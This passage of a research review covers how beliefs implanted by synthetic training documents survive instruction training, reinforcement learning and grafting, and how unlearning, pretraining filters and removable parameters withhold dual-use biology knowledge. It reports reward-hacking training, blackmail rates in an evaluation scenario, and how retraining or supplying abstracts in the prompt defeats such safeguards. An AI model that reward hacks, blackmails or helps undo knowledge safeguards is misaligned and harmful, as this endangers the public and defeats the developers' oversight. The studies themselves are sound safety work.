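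Facts implanted by direct weight editing are less durable. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that they fade more under fine-tuning than facts from pretraining do, possibly because an edit changes only a few layers or relies on a single phrasing. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning removed edits made with AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues compared with synthetic documents, more easily than those made with an older method, MEMIT. In one test of 1,000 MEMIT edits, unrelated fine-tuning slightly raised the success rate, so some edits that had seemed to fail began to work.

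### After instruction training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a commercial model usually goes through instruction training and reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Few studies track an implanted claim through both stages.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether taught facts survive instruction training. They trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI with a strong concern for animal welfare, then on 200,000 instruction examples. The documents also mentioned invented entities, such as companies. After the instruction training, the model gave a probability of about 94% that these entities were real, compared with 53% for a model not trained on the documents.

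The model scored 46 out of 100 for concern for animals, compared with 29 for the model trained without the documents and 66 for one trained on them *after* instruction training. The facts in the documents therefore survived better than the behaviour. But the test used only 200,000 examples, a fraction of what a commercial developer would use, and no reinforcement learning.

Nutter and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Nemotron Super 120B, which another team had trained on documents about good values before its instruction training. In the test scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

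| Stage | Blackmails: with the documents | Blackmails: without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0% | 19% |
| After instruction training | 31.5% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

With 400 attempts per model, the gap after instruction training could be due to chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning almost certainly isn't. Some of the effect survived, even though the model went from never blackmailing anyone to doing so in nearly a third of attempts. The first row comes from the other team's tests, so comparisons with it are rough.

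In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the lasting effect of the training documents depended on how closely the test resembled them. OpenAI trained one version of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. After instruction training and reinforcement learning, the two versions still differed on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, but showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Anthropic had earlier reported that such changes could often persist through later training.

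In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted claim affects what a model learns later. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable, and the model then defended this view even in debates. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. Learning to do this can cause emergent misalignment. Next, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack its tests.

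The model became more misaligned after learning to hack than models that had learned to hack without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. If it had fully accepted the claim, learning to hack should not have made it misbehave elsewhere.

Documents that taught a *new* connection worked as intended. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and after the same reinforcement learning, the model reasoned this way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association that shapes later learning but can't easily override an existing one. The evidence comes from one model and only 24 training steps. They also seem to have tested the model's belief before the reinforcement learning, so the study shows how the claim affected later learning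 rather than how long the model kept believing it.

None of these studies tracks a refusal to discuss a topic through both stages. The closest evidence comes from training a censored Qwen3 model on ordinary chat examples, and the results were mixed. There are still few measurements of how well topic refusals survive ordinary commercial training.

### From one model version to the next

All these results concern further training of the same weights. A developer who trains the next version from scratch discards those weights, so a claim survives only if it is also in the new training data. It could come from the original synthetic documents, the old model's outputs, or web pages that repeat it. A developer can also reuse the examples that taught a restriction. Political restrictions have appeared in Qwen models from version 2.5 to 3.8, but outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba carried them over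 in weights or in data.

Nutter and colleagues describe a way to move a claim between versions that share the same pretrained model. They train the pretrained model on the synthetic documents, record the weight change Δ, and add it to a later version:

θ_new = θ_later + Δ

They call this grafting. In OLMo 3 32B, a single Δ worked on every later version they tried, including those trained with reinforcement learning. Grafting changed behaviour less than training the final version directly. The instruction model scored 42 instead of 57, and the reasoning model scored 51 instead of 55.

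Grafting also causes less spillover. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished Qwen3-14B directly on synthetic documents, the model assigned a 53% probability to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. That probability was 18% with grafting and 3% in the original model.

The method depends on the shared starting point. A model pretrained from scratch would store its knowledge in a different arrangement of weights, so the old Δ would probably have no useful effect and the developer would have to teach the claim again.

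## Restricted biology: hidden knowledge against knowledge never learned

Training a model to withhold a subject usually leaves the knowledge in its weights, as it did in the censored Qwen3 models. If the knowledge could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer would rather the model didn't have it, especially if the weights will be public. The developer can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), or remove the subject from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it.

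Researchers study both approaches with harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Some use medicine or the dates of historical events. Others use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that come close to the dangerous material.

### Testing whether a fact is gone

After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the unwanted subject, but it may have either lost the facts or learned to give wrong answers about facts it still has. Deeb and Roger devised a test to distinguish the two cases in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and then ask about the others.

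The facts have to be independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. For example, two facts in the collection are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose a model gets both dates wrong after unlearning, but gives the right year for Pac-Man once a tester retrains it on the Spanish date alone. The Spanish date gives no clue to the Pac-Man date, so the model must have known the Pac-Man date all along. Unlearning had only taught it to suppress dates, and relearning one date weakened the suppression of both.

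A single right answer could be luck, so the test needs many facts. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 four-way questions correctly before unlearning and 30 afterwards. The tester retrains it on 400 other unlearned facts, and it then gets 72 of the same 100 questions right. Guessing would give about 25, so most of the missing facts were still there. Deeb and Roger measure this with

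recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

If the original model still scores 80 after retraining, the recovery rate is 90%. A model that had lost the facts would still have a rate of about 31% (25 ÷ 80).

They also define erasure exactly. An unlearning process U erases the answer Y from weights θ if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

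where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the pretraining text had reflected this, the weights after unlearning should be no different.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The first runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted facts, and the second trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other subjects fell by at most 5%, then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until the model was only guessing on other subjects, its accuracy on the removed dates was still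 high after retraining.

Recovering the facts shows that they were hidden, but they may still be in the model even if the test fails to recover them. For example, a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then not release the others. To check that the test can find well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test worked in this case, but the researchers had chosen how the facts were hidden.

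### A correction about newly taught facts

The paper's first version reported that retraining also recovered birthdays that the researchers had taught by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned. A conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and a few names did appear more than once, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced them and reran the experiment. The recovery rate was then below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, close to what guessing would give, but it stayed high for RMU.

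So unlearning seems able to erase some facts that the model learned recently through fine-tuning. The correction doesn't change the results for pretrained facts, but it weakens studies that teach a model made-up facts, unlearn them, and present the result as evidence that the method would work on dangerous knowledge. An implanted claim might also be easier to erase than an ordinary fact, but the evidence comes from one dataset of names and years, and a claim taught through 40,000 varied documents could be much harder to remove.

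### Forgetting one skill and losing another

Unlearning can also fail to remove what it is meant to remove. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) studied skills instead of facts, using 21 two-choice tasks. They first trained Llama 2 7B to do a task well, then continued training on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. A model that had forgotten the skill would get 50% of new questions right.

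This worked on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On science questions, the model gave near-random answers to the questions it had trained on but kept answering new ones correctly, with 86% accuracy on the easier of two question sets. The number of training examples made little difference, since accuracy was 84% with a tenth as many.

Training the model to answer science questions randomly left its answers to other science questions mostly intact but made it answer randomly on the sentence task. Across all the tasks, how much the model forgot depended more on the task it was tested on than on the task it was trained to forget. In the terms used for refusals, the science training had poor coverage and bad spillover, and a developer who tested only the training questions would have missed both.

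Zhang and colleagues couldn't predict the forgetting well. It didn't consistently rise or fall with task difficulty. The model tended to forget more on tasks where its activations varied little between questions, and perhaps where it had been less confident to begin with, though the paper contradicts itself about confidence. Even where the forgetting spread to new questions, a probe could still pick out the right answers from the model's activations. Training on random answers is a crude way to unlearn, so better methods may be more precise, but the direction of the spillover is a reason to test unrelated skills too.

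### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

A model that never learned restricted biology has no such knowledge to hide. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and some without it.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had collected from research papers on the subject, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. The second stage uses a small classifier to check whether the other documents are really about the subject. The "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" version does the same for most of pretraining but uses the classifier in the final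 phase, when the model trains on higher-quality text. Even running both stages throughout adds less than 1% to the computation required.

The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. About a third of that test set was relevant, far more than in ordinary web text, so most of the 8.42% was probably harmless. When the researchers removed only documents that the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher, the share removed fell to 0.94%.

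Losing that much harmless text had little measurable effect on the model's other abilities. Random guessing would score 25% in the first two columns of results.

| Model | Biology questions, all options shown | Biology questions, each answer judged alone | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

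The weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes almost entirely from one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, and is probably due to chance. The strong filter lowered scores by about half a point on average. However, these four tests might miss damage to a specialist field, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size.

The filtered models still did better than guessing when they could see all the options, but this may not reflect knowledge, because the options can hint at the answer. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the original questions right. The researchers had dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

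The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps. According to the paper's summary, earlier safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps, but the introduction gives the limit as several hundred.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's activations on forbidden requests. Before any retraining, the two methods kept biology scores about equally low. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special connection to biology, quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably the clearest sign of the difference between hidden and missing knowledge, because unrelated text can undo suppression without teaching the missing facts.

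### Open books and false documents

A filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right research abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, because the method interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

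This limit matters most for models that can search the web. But someone who can find the right document with a search tool could also find it without the model, so the model may add little. The limit could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted biologists a database to use with the filtered model.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, reasoning that an attacker would then have more to undo. They had Claude rewrite an existing collection of research papers on the subject, either with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone. In many cases they raised the filtered models' scores on the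 biology questions.

False text can teach correct facts only by accident, so the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. They also note that they altered each document separately, so the falsehoods didn't form the kind of coherent account that Slocum and colleagues found important. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of writing false documents than against training on false documents in general, which worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

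### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, with medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring one to preserve. Their method replaces medical words and phrases with a blank marker and leaves the rest of the page. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

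The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew with model size.

A model that hasn't learned medicine may make up answers to medical questions. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Developers would therefore want to train such a model to refuse these questions, but it isn't obvious that a model can recognise a subject it hasn't learned. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other requests. The document-filtered model refused unrelated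 requests almost as often as health questions.

The researchers think the token-filtered model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar words. That would also explain their finding that filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out several subjects might then be unable to set different rules for each.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

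Every filter misses some documents, and the model learns from those. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep the unwanted text in the training data but control where the model stores what it learns from it. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and set those parameters to zero after training. In their main experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.

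| Training text | Which parameters learn from it |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | Only the others, with the reserved ones switched off |
| Unlabelled | All of them |

Switching off the reserved parameters for some of the ordinary text teaches the rest of the model to work without them, so deleting them later does little harm.

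The unlabelled text makes the method tolerant of mistakes. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, they contribute much of the model's prediction of any text on biology. When the model trains on an unlabelled biology article, the training algorithm therefore makes most of its corrections to those parameters, even though it isn't restricted to them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which parameters changed most in response to unlabelled text, and found that the reserved ones changed much more for the unwanted subject than for other text.

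They measured how well this works on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter would have let all of that text through. Leakage was lower in larger models, though even the largest one tested was tiny.

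Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. The harder test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general ability, the model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained with either of two filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. But training it to the same general ability as an unfiltered model took about 5% more computation. Shilov and colleagues expect the method to share filtering's weakness when someone puts the unwanted information in the prompt.

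One training run produces two models, because the developer can keep a copy with the reserved parameters for trusted users. That might justify the extra cost for a company that wants to sell a full version to hospitals and publish a restricted one.

### How much retraining undoes a filter

Filtering increases the training needed to give a model the missing knowledge, but estimates of how much is needed vary enormously. The table shows how many tokens on the removed subject each model had to train on before it predicted text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model did.

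| Safeguard | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*: medicine, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

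RMU looks slightly better than filtering in the last column only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered.

Their own method, suppression, uses some of the documents that the filter removed. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, the model takes one step of reverse training on medical text, which makes that text less likely. Reverse training is also one of the unlearning methods that failed Deeb and Roger's test. But when used throughout pretraining, it made the filtered model need about 20 times as much retraining, and this advantage grew with model size. The model also lost some ability in biology, though less than in medicine.

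By this measure, document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. The gap is probably partly due to what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi retrained on medical research papers and tested how well the model predicted more of them, but their unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages. Some of the early improvement may therefore have come from learning the style of research papers, which a model can pick up quickly without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, and style doesn't help much with those. The studies also differ in model size, subject and retraining settings, so their figures are useful for comparing safeguards within a study but don't show how much retraining it generally takes to undo a filter.

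Even suppression failed after the model was trained on an amount of text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data. An attacker would still have to find suitable text on the dangerous subject, which attacks on hidden knowledge don't always require.
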